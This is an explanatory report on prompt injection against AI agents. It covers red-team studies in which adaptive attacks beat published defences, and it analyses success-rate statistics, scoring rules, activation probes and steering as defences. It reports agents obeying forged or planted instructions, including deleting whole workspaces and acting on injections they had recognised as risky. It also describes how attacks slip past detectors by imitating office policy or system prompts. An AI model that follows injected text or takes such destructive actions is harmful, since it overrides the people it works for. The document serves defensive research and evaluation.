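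In one demonstration, Breitinger and colleagues put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk with a note that falsely described them as pictures of a triceratops. They asked a small model, gemma-4-12b, whether the disk contained pictures classified as rhinos. It answered no and cited the note. The model couldn't view the photographs because the software passed it files only as text. When the researchers gave it a tool for viewing them, it pointed out the contradiction, though the same change worked for only one of the two models they tried. The note also included an instruction to disregard the old label, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the false claim. The researchers ran each demonstration only once.

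In another demonstration, the model considered whether a planted instruction might be an attack and then followed it anyway. Training could target this failure of obedience directly by teaching the model to act on its suspicion, but in the first demonstration the model had nothing to be suspicious of until it could see the photographs.

False claims don't always work. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which planted code comments claiming the code had already been audited did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models reviewing it. This is real counter-evidence, but the benchmark had only 100 samples, according to Liu and Gao (2026) in *Trusting the Tool*, and a test of that size can miss a moderate effect. They also cite contrary results, including one in which attackers who kept revising the description of a code change got 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities past automated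 reviewers, though cruder versions sometimes backfired by raising suspicion.

Liu and Gao ran a larger and better-controlled test, which included no instructions from an attacker. They asked models to find vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions and gave them notes from an analysis program. Some notes were true, and others falsely described a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing. The researchers compared each false note with a true one about the same operation, to separate the effect of false information from the effect of adding any note. The study covered 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions and eleven model configurations.

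False assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 percentage points for one DeepSeek model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven further models. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy. A warning seems to make the model look for the supposedly missing check and find it, whereas an assurance gives it no reason to look. False assurances therefore help an attacker who wants to hide a flaw.

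This may partly explain why the comments about earlier audits failed. A comment comes from whoever wrote the code, while the notes came from a tool the model was given to rely on and made specific claims about specific lines. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The best such wording worked in development but failed on new data. Accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points on 300 new pairs when the model checked each note against the code in a separate step and was then shown which notes had failed. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant. This method works because the model can check the notes against the code. The accounts agent can compare the new account number with the supplier's old one, but the two would also differ after an honest change of banks.

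### Is the agent being conned?

In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), OpenAI writes that the most effective real attacks of this kind increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away information or access. Its example is an e-mail, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that presented the theft of employee data as routine office work. The e-mail succeeded in half of the attempts with one particular user request. OpenAI argues that detecting such an attack with a filter becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

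The post likens the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie about a missing parcel, and the company doesn't expect its workers to catch every lie, so it also limits how much staff can refund. OpenAI wants similar outside limits on the harm a deceived agent can do.

One objection is that this comparison excuses a technical flaw. A customer service worker may believe a lying customer but won't mistake the customer for the manager. Models do make that kind of mistake, and Edelman and colleagues proved that even a tiny network could avoid it in a simplified format. Describing role confusion as gullibility makes a defect that developers might repair look like an unavoidable part of dealing with the public.

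Ox Security has made a similar complaint about Anthropic, over a weakness in MCP that could let attackers run commands on a server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* reports that Anthropic called the behaviour expected, since the user has to approve the change involved, and that Ox accused the industry of "shifting the blame" to developers. That dispute is about ordinary software, and a code fix might settle it. In a later case, closer to the subject of this report, a malicious server used a standing permission to obtain a sensitive file. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* gives Ox's paraphrase of Anthropic's reply, that detection by the model is a best-effort heuristic and not a security boundary.

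The objection applies to some extent even to OpenAI's own example. The e-mail claimed that the assistant was fully authorised to retrieve employee profiles, but a stranger's e-mail can't grant that authority. A model that followed the instruction hierarchy would have grounds to refuse, however convincing the office jargon was. The objection is stronger in case A, where the attack depends entirely on the model mistaking a stranger for the clerk.

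It doesn't work for case B, where the e-mail claims only authority that the supplier has. OpenAI's comparison fits well here, because a careful human clerk with only the e-mail to go on could make the same payment.

OpenAI also expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person does. That is plausible when a lie contains an inconsistency that a better reader would notice. But if an honest supplier could have sent the identical e-mail, the agent can't detect the lie by reading more closely. The clerk would do better to phone the supplier on a number the company already had. An agent could be trained to ask for that call, but it would still need information from outside the inbox.

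## What red-teaming can show

A developer can find out whether the accounts agent falls for either fraud by trying both on a test copy. In red-teaming, a person or another language model writes an attack, runs the agent on it, scores what the agent did, and uses the score to write a better attack. This repeats until an attack works reliably or the testers run out of time or money.

In many published tests, the testers run a fixed list of attacks without rewriting them and report the share that succeed. The attacks are often ones that worked on older models. The reported share estimates the average probability that an attack on the list will get the agent to carry out the attacker's task. An adaptive attacker instead searches for an attack with a high probability of success, including attacks that nobody has listed. The average can be close to 0 while the best attack succeeds nearly every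 time.

Fixed lists of attacks are still useful because they take few resources to run, they let developers check that a new model hasn't become vulnerable to an old attack, and some real attackers only copy what others have published.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the two measurements can differ. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. For most of these, the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

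The researchers used four kinds of attacker. The first was a program that used the target model's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording would help, though the researchers found this method unreliable. The second was a language model that proposed attacks, and the researchers updated its weights to favour those that scored well. The third was a search program that kept the most promising attacks and had a language model vary them. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people who attacked the defences in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacker they thought most likely to succeed.

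Two of the twelve defences target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. The other ten target prompt injection, and the table gives results for nine of them.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
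| StruQ | Trains the model on example attacks | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen the text with a separate detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens the text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

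Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. The red-teaming attacks got past the tenth defence, DataSentinel, in every case by redefining the model's task instead of overriding the detector's test instruction.

Most of the attacks that beat the trained defences impersonated system prompts. Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked like routine office policy, with no obvious sign that they were meant to override the user. A detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text.

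Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and gave the search program access to each detector's confidence score, advantages that a criminal might lack. An outsider who e-mails the accounts agent sees only whether the money arrives, and every failed attempt may alert the clerk. However, an outsider who can buy the same agent can practise on it in private. The researchers argue that security testing normally assumes a well-equipped attacker who knows the defence, and that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. That standard is right for deciding whether an attack is possible, but less useful for estimating how much money the company will lose next year.

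Human attackers did better than the automated search. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the five hundred human competitors together succeeded in all of them. That is a large red team, but its members had only limited feedback from the systems they attacked. A developer whose automated attacker finds nothing therefore can't assume that people would also fail.

### How much a zero rules out

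In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), the independent researcher Leong planted notices in agents' memories that falsely claimed the authority to order a deletion of files. Anthropic's models carried out none of these deletions in more than 2,400 trials. A follow-up tested two models with five increasingly strong claims of authority and again found no deletions in 300 trials.

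Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability *p* in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If every attempt fails, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is about 1% for 300 trials and about 0.13% for 2,400. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of failing all 300 trials.

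These bounds hold only for attacks drawn in the same way as the ones in the test. A different attack, which Leong describes as blending into the context, made Claude Sonnet 4.6 delete the files in 69.3% of trials. In another experiment, Leong replaced the forged notice with a casual request from a colleague, who gave a reason but claimed no authority. Each of the ten models tested then deleted files in at least 71 of 150 trials. The ten included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had never done so after reading the forged notice. Nothing in that set-up prohibited the deletion, but the result shows that the models' earlier restraint wasn't a general reluctance to act on unverified notes.

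Anthropic's models probably treat a grand claim of authority as a warning sign, so a text without one doesn't set off the same reaction. The models' stated suspicions are also a poor guide to what is forged. When Leong told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check its context for problems, the model described a harmless maintenance note as fabricated or unverifiable in all 150 trials.

A commercial test had a similar outcome. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an Auto Mode that replaces permission requests with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Anthropic hired an outside firm to test Auto Mode's resistance to prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then wrote a targeted attack that succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of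 a small number of attempts.

If all 720 of the firm's runs were independent, the upper bound would be 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are closer to one observation than to ten independent ones, and counting each scenario once gives a bound of about 4%. Rehberger's result is far above both figures but doesn't contradict them, because his attack came from outside the firm's set. While the agent worked on an ordinary request, his attack led it to make choices that each looked reasonable and ended with it running his code. The attack never told the agent to do anything harmful, so a test made up of hidden instructions would probably miss an attack of this kind, however often the testers repeated it.

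### One attempt and a hundred attempts

Sending another e-mail costs an attacker almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 63%. A company whose agent reads thousands of e-mails a month therefore misjudges its risk if it finds a 1% success rate reassuring.

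Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, very strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

The shortfall makes sense if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt in the other 63% has an independent 7.5% chance of success. The averages would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the published figures. Other patterns would also fit, but all of them must include scenarios where many attempts in a row fail.

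This should not reassure the company, because a patient attacker is almost certain to succeed in the vulnerable scenarios. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, attackers' success depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. Against an agent that operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards switched on. A company can't tell from an average across settings whether its own agent is vulnerable.

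An attacker who sees why one attack text failed can improve the next, so the chance of success may rise with each attempt. Repeating an identical text can be nearly useless, particularly if the developer has set the model to give the same output each time.

Automated attackers can also repeat one technique in different wording. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* describes a study that ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on the same 560 tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. Once a tool found a trick that worked, it tended to reuse it on task after task. Both tools had checks meant to keep their attacks varied, but the checks measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters. PISmith found more attacks, yet the model retrained on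 them was easier to attack than the one retrained on RL-Hammer's. The number of successful attacks is therefore a bad measure of how many kinds of attack a red team has found. Counting distinct techniques would be better, although the researchers haven't checked their automatic method of counting them against human judgement.

### What counts as a success

The scoring rule can change a result more than tenfold. In the largest comparison, Leong gave 29 models 50 differently worded notices that falsely claimed authority, while another record contained an instruction to preserve a project directory. The agents had a tool that deletes everything in any directory they name. Leong scored the same 14,294 valid trials in three ways.

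| What counts as a successful attack | Average rate | Models above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A deletion that names the protected directory | 1.21% | 4 of 29 |
| A deletion that would include the protected directory | 12.9% | 13 of 29 |
| Any deletion | 20.2% | 16 of 29 |

None of the notices named a directory, so the agents had to choose one, and most chose the whole workspace. On a real computer this would normally delete the protected directory too, but under the narrowest rule it counts as a failed attack. Leong fixed that rule before collecting any data and chose the middle one after seeing the results. The middle rule still seems closer to the harm a company would care about, even though changing a rule afterwards is usually a reason for distrust, because a researcher can pick whichever version gives the more exciting answer. The figure under the middle rule is also uncertain, since the file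 system was simulated and the 95% interval runs from 6.6% to 20.1%.

In the October 2026 version of the paper, the source of all these figures, Leong withdraws the first version's main interpretation. He no longer reports the 1.21% on its own or treats an automatic "detection" score as evidence that models recognise forgeries. The score came from a search for certain phrases, which also counted replies saying there was no sign of fabrication. By that score, GPT-4.1-mini had detected the false authority in 98.7% of trials. It had called the deletion tool in 99.3%, so it appeared to recognise the forgery and obey it anyway. When Leong repeated the experiment, the search flagged all 150 of the model's replies. Two other models acted as judges, and one found no replies that treated the claim as fabricated, while the other found one. GPT-4.1-mini had apparently examined the notice, found it plausible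 and acted on it.

Two more of Leong's checks show that a 0% attack success rate can be uninformative. In one campaign, all 500 trials of GPT-5.5 had ended in technical errors, which the software recorded as failed attacks. A repeat with working trials also gave 0%, so the original conclusion was correct, but only by luck. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash Preview carried out none of 50 deletions that the user had authorised, so its 0% under attack in the same set-up is no evidence of resistance. To check for this problem, Edelman and colleagues had the real user make the attacker's requests.

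Details that seem harmless also changed the rates. Leong varied how the host laid out the conversation, including which role's message contained the attack and how the final request was worded. With the same set of notices, GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell from 28.8% to 5.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rose from 19.2% to 54.8%. If a developer tests one layout and ships another, the measured rate may not apply to the shipped agent.

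The exact rates may be unreliable because one person did all of this work, released no data or code with the new version, and reached the commercial models through an intermediary that doesn't verify which model answered. The lesson about scoring doesn't depend on those rates, because deleting a workspace clearly deletes the projects inside it.

### What current models score

Developers now publish attack success rates for several attempts as well as for one. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which used Gray Swan's benchmark for injections in content that an agent reads. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of Astra, with its safeguards enabled, on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks from competitions held earlier that year, covering coding,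 computer use and other tools. Gray Swan has also launched a public tracker, covered in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
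| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | iAfrica |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different rates, so the two companies can't have run identical tests. The attacks, the safeguards or the version of the model may have differed. Opus 5's 2.0% therefore shouldn't be compared directly with Astra's 8.5%, but Sol can serve as a common reference for a rough comparison. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in one test, and Astra's was about a third of Sol's in the other, which suggests that Opus 5 was harder to attack than Astra.

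The progress looks real. Opus 5 let through 0.2% of single attempts, less than half the rate of Opus 4.8. On the tracker, Anthropic's models rank close behind the two Gemini models at the top, and Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But at least the OpenAI figures come from attacks that existed before the test, and fifteen attempts from such a collection can be far weaker than fifteen by someone who studies each failure. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. If he is right, some attacks still succeed partly because models mistake the source of a text.

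OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker for adaptive testing, which the company trained to find new weaknesses because its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol as 3.77% for attacks hidden in outside content and about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat. OpenAI reports that the rate for hidden attacks fell to 0.21% per query for Astra.

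The 0.21% attack success rate probably understates Astra's vulnerability, because OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train it. At that rate, fifteen independent attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time, well below the 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks. The two tests use different tasks, which could also explain the gap, but a model may well do better against the kind of attacker it trained with than against unfamiliar ones.

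The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes the most confident claim. It reports that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even "may have solved" is too strong for this result. If the scenarios were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would still be 2.3%, and that bound would apply only to attacks like those tested.

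### Successes and failures carry different weight

One successful attack proves that an attack path exists, provided that someone checks what the agent did. Nasr and colleagues verified their successful attacks by hand, because automatic scorers are models that an attack can also fool. Rehberger's sample is too small to give a precise rate, but it shows that the path existed. To turn successes into a rate, testers have to state who was attacking, how many attempts and what feedback the attacker had, and what counted as success. Without those details, a company can't tell whether the rate applies to its own attackers.

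For case B, the red team hardly needs to search for an attack. It can take an honest supplier's notice of new bank details and change the account number. The agent will accept the false notice about as often as it accepts honest ones, so a low attack success rate may only mean that the agent is also rejecting honest notices it should process.

In case A, failure to find a working attack is some evidence that none exists, and stronger evidence if the attackers were skilled and had many attempts, but it is not proof. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible e-mails of 100 tokens, and a red team can test only a tiny fraction of them. To show that none of them works as an attack, a developer would need to know something about how the model processes all of them, including those nobody has written.

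## Reading the model's activations

The model computes activations for every e-mail it reads, including e-mails a red team never thought to test. If successful forgeries always produced the same pattern in these activations, a developer could look for that pattern without having to anticipate each attack. Researchers use activations to explain why an attack worked, to detect attacks while the agent is running, and to repair the model by changing the activations.

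Detection, explanation and repair need different evidence. A detector only needs a signal that is present in attacks and absent from ordinary mail, whatever the reason. An explanation needs a signal that affects what the model does. A repair needs a signal that the host can alter to improve the agent's behaviour.

### How a probe learns

The formula below turns a linear probe's score for a token, *w*·*h* + *b*, into a probability *p* that some property is present:

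*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

To train the probe, a researcher collects examples with known answers, setting *y* to 1 where the property is present and 0 where it is absent. The researcher runs the model on them and records the activations, leaving the model's own weights alone. A program then looks for the *w* and *b* that make this sum as small as possible:

−Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)] + λ‖*w*‖²

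The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part penalises large weights, which tend to fit chance patterns in the training examples. Researchers usually repeat this for several layers of the model and test the result on new examples.

The probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may not be what the researcher intended. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) found this problem in the standard way of testing injection detectors on AgentDojo, which compares moments when the agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversations. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable points and make the tool output longer. A classifier that saw only seven numbers about position and length, and nothing from inside the model, had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98,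 hardly worse than the real probes' 0.97 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so guessing gives 0.5.

The researchers then tested the probes on harmless text at the same point in the same task. They also trained new probes on such cases, leaving out the harmless instructions. The table gives median alarm rates over six open models, in applications included in the probes' training data.

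| What the agent has just read | Standard probe | Probe trained on matched cases |
|---|---|---|
| The usual tool output, with no injection | 80% | 17% |
| A harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction meant for a person | 90% | 33% |
| The attacker's request in plain text | 98% | 96% |

The standard probe had mostly learned to recognise the moment and the formatting. Better training examples fixed much of this, but in unfamiliar applications the new probe caught only 58% of the plain-text requests. It also flagged 33% of harmless instructions, which would be a nuisance in a supplier inbox, where such instructions are common.

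### Comparing the model's reading with the host's record

Edelman and colleagues' detector compares the role the host gave each message with a probe's estimate of the role the model assigned to each token. It raises an alarm if part of a tool message looks like user text in the activations. This means that nobody has to define an attack in advance. In case A, the detector would raise an alarm when the model mistook the outsider's e-mail for the clerk's request.

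The researchers first tried asking the model who had sent each passage. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B attributed every forged passage to someone other than the tool, which revealed the forgeries. But when the injection also included instructions for answering that question, this method detected 0% of the forgeries on Gemma and 25% on Qwen. The probe, which doesn't depend on the model's answer, still detected all of them.

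Edelman and colleagues trained the probe on conversations that contained each model's real special tokens and role labels, but with random tokens as the messages and no attacks. The probe learned to separate tokens in tool messages from tokens in user and assistant messages. The random text gave no clue about the speaker, so the probe had to rely on how the model's activations reflect the structure of the conversation. Each training run used 86,650 conversations, with eight tool tokens and eight others from each, and the probe read the activations of every layer at once.

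Ye and colleagues had trained their role probes on single messages. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on whole conversations, and they credit this change with turning an inconsistent research tool into a working detector. The detector scores each token in a tool message and gives the message the highest of those scores. An attacker therefore can't hide a forged passage by padding it with harmless text, which would lower an average score.

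The researchers compared this detector, the random-token probe, with three others at false-positive rates of up to 1%, meaning at most one false alarm per hundred clean conversations. The first was the best of more than a hundred role probes trained using Ye and colleagues' approach. The second was trained on injections that imitate only a user's wording, and the third on those plus injections with forged formatting. The random-token probe outperformed all three, and on both models it could catch more than 99% of the attacks with no false positives.

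The 99% figure covers only injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs. That is reasonable for a second line of defence, since injections that never work do no harm. The absence of false alarms is less conclusive. The test had 2,156 clean conversations, so by the earlier formula for zero failures, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.14%. The researchers also read the result off a curve covering every possible alarm threshold, while a company has to choose one threshold in advance.

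Edelman and colleagues state that their method can detect only role spoofing. If the model recognises an e-mail as tool output and obeys it anyway, the method finds no mismatch between the role the model assigns to the text and the host's label. The method also assumes that the host's label is correct. HERMES, the agent that copies its notes into the system prompt, can give a stranger's text a system label. If the model then treats the text as system text, the two roles match and the method does not flag it.

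### Detectors that look for a new task or an instruction

An earlier method, TaskTracker, published by Abdelnabi and colleagues in 2025, looks for task drift, in which outside text diverts the model from the user's task to another. As Kale and Vishwanath describe it, TaskTracker records the activations before and after the model processes the outside text and classifies the difference between them. Both recordings come from the same conversation, so position and earlier content matter less. The method doesn't check who is speaking, so it could catch an injection even when the model correctly identifies it as text from a web page. It suits the accounts agent less well, because suppliers' e-mails are supposed to give that agent new tasks.

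Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes probes, used in many of the company's products, that screen each tool's output for planted instructions before the model can respond to it. Edelman and colleagues describe them as linear probes. In a test on coding tasks, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. When Opus 5 reasoned before answering, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded without the probes and 0.18% with them. The number of scenarios with at least one success fell from 13 to 4.

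Lowering the success rate per attempt may do little to stop an attacker who keeps trying. For the older Claude Opus 4.8 without reasoning, the probes cut that rate by about three-quarters, from 17.44% to 4.11%. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 26 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. When Opus 5 operated a graphical interface, the attacker succeeded in one of 14 scenarios both with and without the probes.

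The system card also qualifies the claim that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in the browser. No attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios when Opus 5 had both the probes and a separate classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With neither safeguard, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios when the model reasoned first and in 15 when it didn't. Anthropic tested the two safeguards together here, so the result doesn't show how much the probes contributed. The tests also measured only attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have got a perfect score.

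### How many alarms are real

Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If a share π of inputs are attacks, and the detector flags a share *d* of attacks and a share *f* of harmless inputs, then the share of alarms that are real is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose 100 of every million inputs are attacks, and the detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 0.5% of harmless inputs. It catches 99 attacks and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. Catching all 100 attacks would barely change that share. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. A developer would need to test about 30,000 harmless inputs without a false alarm to establish a rate that low with 95% confidence.

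Whether 2% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. A clerk who has to review 50 harmless e-mails for every fraudulent one will probably start approving them unread. Kale and Vishwanath describe a system in which the probe sends suspicious text to a slower check, such as a second language model, instead of blocking it. At roughly one second per check, 5,100 alarms take about 85 minutes of computing, while checking all million inputs would take 278 hours. The drawback is that the system misses any attack that gets past either the probe or the second model.

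For this arrangement, Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. Their improved probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in those applications, and 82% in new ones.

### Detecting an injection and detecting its success

A detector can identify injections reliably but still be poor at identifying which ones succeed. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five internal signals on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The researchers, who work for the security vendor Operant AI, ran 2,000 attacks on each model and sorted them by whether the model did what the attacker asked. The table gives AUROCs.

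| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shifting from the user's task to outside text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Probe for having just read an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe measuring resemblance to system text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Concepts related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
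| Probe separating clean from injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Every figure in the table compares one group of attacks, either successful or failed, with the same 1,000 harmless inputs. The table therefore shows which group stands out more from harmless text, but the 0.949 does not measure how well the signal tells successful attacks from failed ones.

Another study, *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), did make the direct comparison. Gupta and Tembey report that its probe for detecting injections had an AUROC of 1.000 at that task, but only 0.707 at ranking attacks by whether they succeeded. A probe trained on success itself had an AUROC of 0.953.

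Gupta and Tembey suggest that blatant injections leave a strong trace and are easy for the model to reject, while subtle ones leave a weaker trace and work more often. This is plausible, but their choice of attacks may have widened the gap. They replaced some failed attacks with reworded versions that succeeded, all made with the same recipe. These make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so a signal could have picked up the recipe's wording. They make up only 7% on Qwen, where the same three signals still favoured successful attacks, so the recipe is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

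A company that buys a detector because it did well on a test full of blatant attacks may get one that mostly catches e-mails its agent would have ignored. Detectors also can't be relied on when attackers optimise against them. One probe in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) caught every attack before this optimisation and about 48% after it, though *BASIS* did better in a small test.

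### Information that a model may not use

A probe can show that some information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, and the model's later layers may not use the pattern the probe finds.

A model may fail to act even when it notices an attack. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on a small model, Qwen3-8B. In 47% of the 634 turns where a probe had correctly flagged an injection, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend against it.

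Leong trained probes to identify which of four sources an instruction came from: the system prompt, the user, a retrieved document or memory. The instructions were identical across sources. On four open-weight models, the probes were right 97.5% to 100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was already close to its maximum at layer 0, the output of the model's first block, where the model has done little processing. It fell to chance when Leong removed the role markers and other delimiters. The probes apparently relied on formatting, so their accuracy is not good evidence that the models represent which sources to trust but fail to act on it.

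A stricter test kept the formatting constant between sources, but the wording still revealed the source. The probe could perfectly separate two phrases that attributed an instruction to the same source, so it was detecting the wording and not necessarily the source. Accuracy was high at layer 0, which made the whole test uninterpretable under a rule Leong had set in advance. The test therefore doesn't show that the models lack a more abstract representation of who is speaking.

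Researchers use steering to test whether a model uses a signal by changing that signal while the model runs. They replace the activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction associated with the signal and α sets the strength of the change. Leong steered seven models along the direction that separates system text from memory text. The models had been about to call or at least mention a file-deletion tool, and steering did not stop them from mentioning it in any of 1,895 trials.

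This is weak evidence that the models ignore the signal. Leong scored each trial only by whether the output named the tool, so a deletion that steering turned into a refusal naming the tool would have counted as unchanged. Leong also steered the models along a direction associated with refusing requests, to check that the method could change anything. This control passed a preset threshold on only two of the seven models, so steering may have been too weak. When Leong repeated the main experiment on one of the other five, Qwen2.5-32B, the steered and unsteered outputs were identical in all 400 trials.

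### Repairing the model by steering it

Balp-Straffon and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by steering it. They chose Llama-3.1-8B because it follows the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts with the user. Just before the model replied, a probe on its activations predicted with 97% accuracy whether it would follow the system prompt or the user. A classifier given only a description of the conflict, such as its type and the style of each instruction, was 80% accurate.

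The researchers then tried to make the model follow the system prompt in four conflicts about format and style, such as whether to reply in structured data or plain prose. They trained a probe on each conflict and steered the model along the average of the four probes' directions. At the best steering strength, the share of usable replies that followed the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. They had to discard broken text before scoring, because another setting appeared to reach 27.6% even though 98.3% of its replies were repetition loops.

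The direction that best separated the two outcomes was a poor choice for steering. It raised the share to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations when the system and the user win, the simplest direction between them is μ₊ − μ₋. The best separator was

*v* = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ describes how much the activations vary within each group. Multiplying by its inverse favours directions in which the activations normally vary little, because a small difference there is a reliable sign of the outcome. But later layers may hardly respond to a push in such a direction. In Llama, the two formulas gave directions that were almost at right angles, although both separated the outcomes. A developer who has built an excellent detector therefore can't assume that its *w* will also work as a repair.

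Even after the repair, the model failed to follow the system prompt in nearly half of the conflicts, and two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction hardly improved. The experiment tested one small model on harmless instructions, with no attacker. It also gave the system prompt more weight relative to the user's instructions, whereas in case A the model must stop treating a stranger's e-mail as the clerk's words. Pushing the model to disregard all instructions in tool messages would also stop the agent from processing honest suppliers' requests.

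### Why the mismatch detector is silent in case B

In case B, the host labels the supplier's e-mail as tool output, and a model that reads it correctly also treats it as tool output. The detector of Edelman and colleagues finds no mismatch because the host's label and the model's reading agree. A more accurate probe would only confirm that the e-mail came through the inbox.

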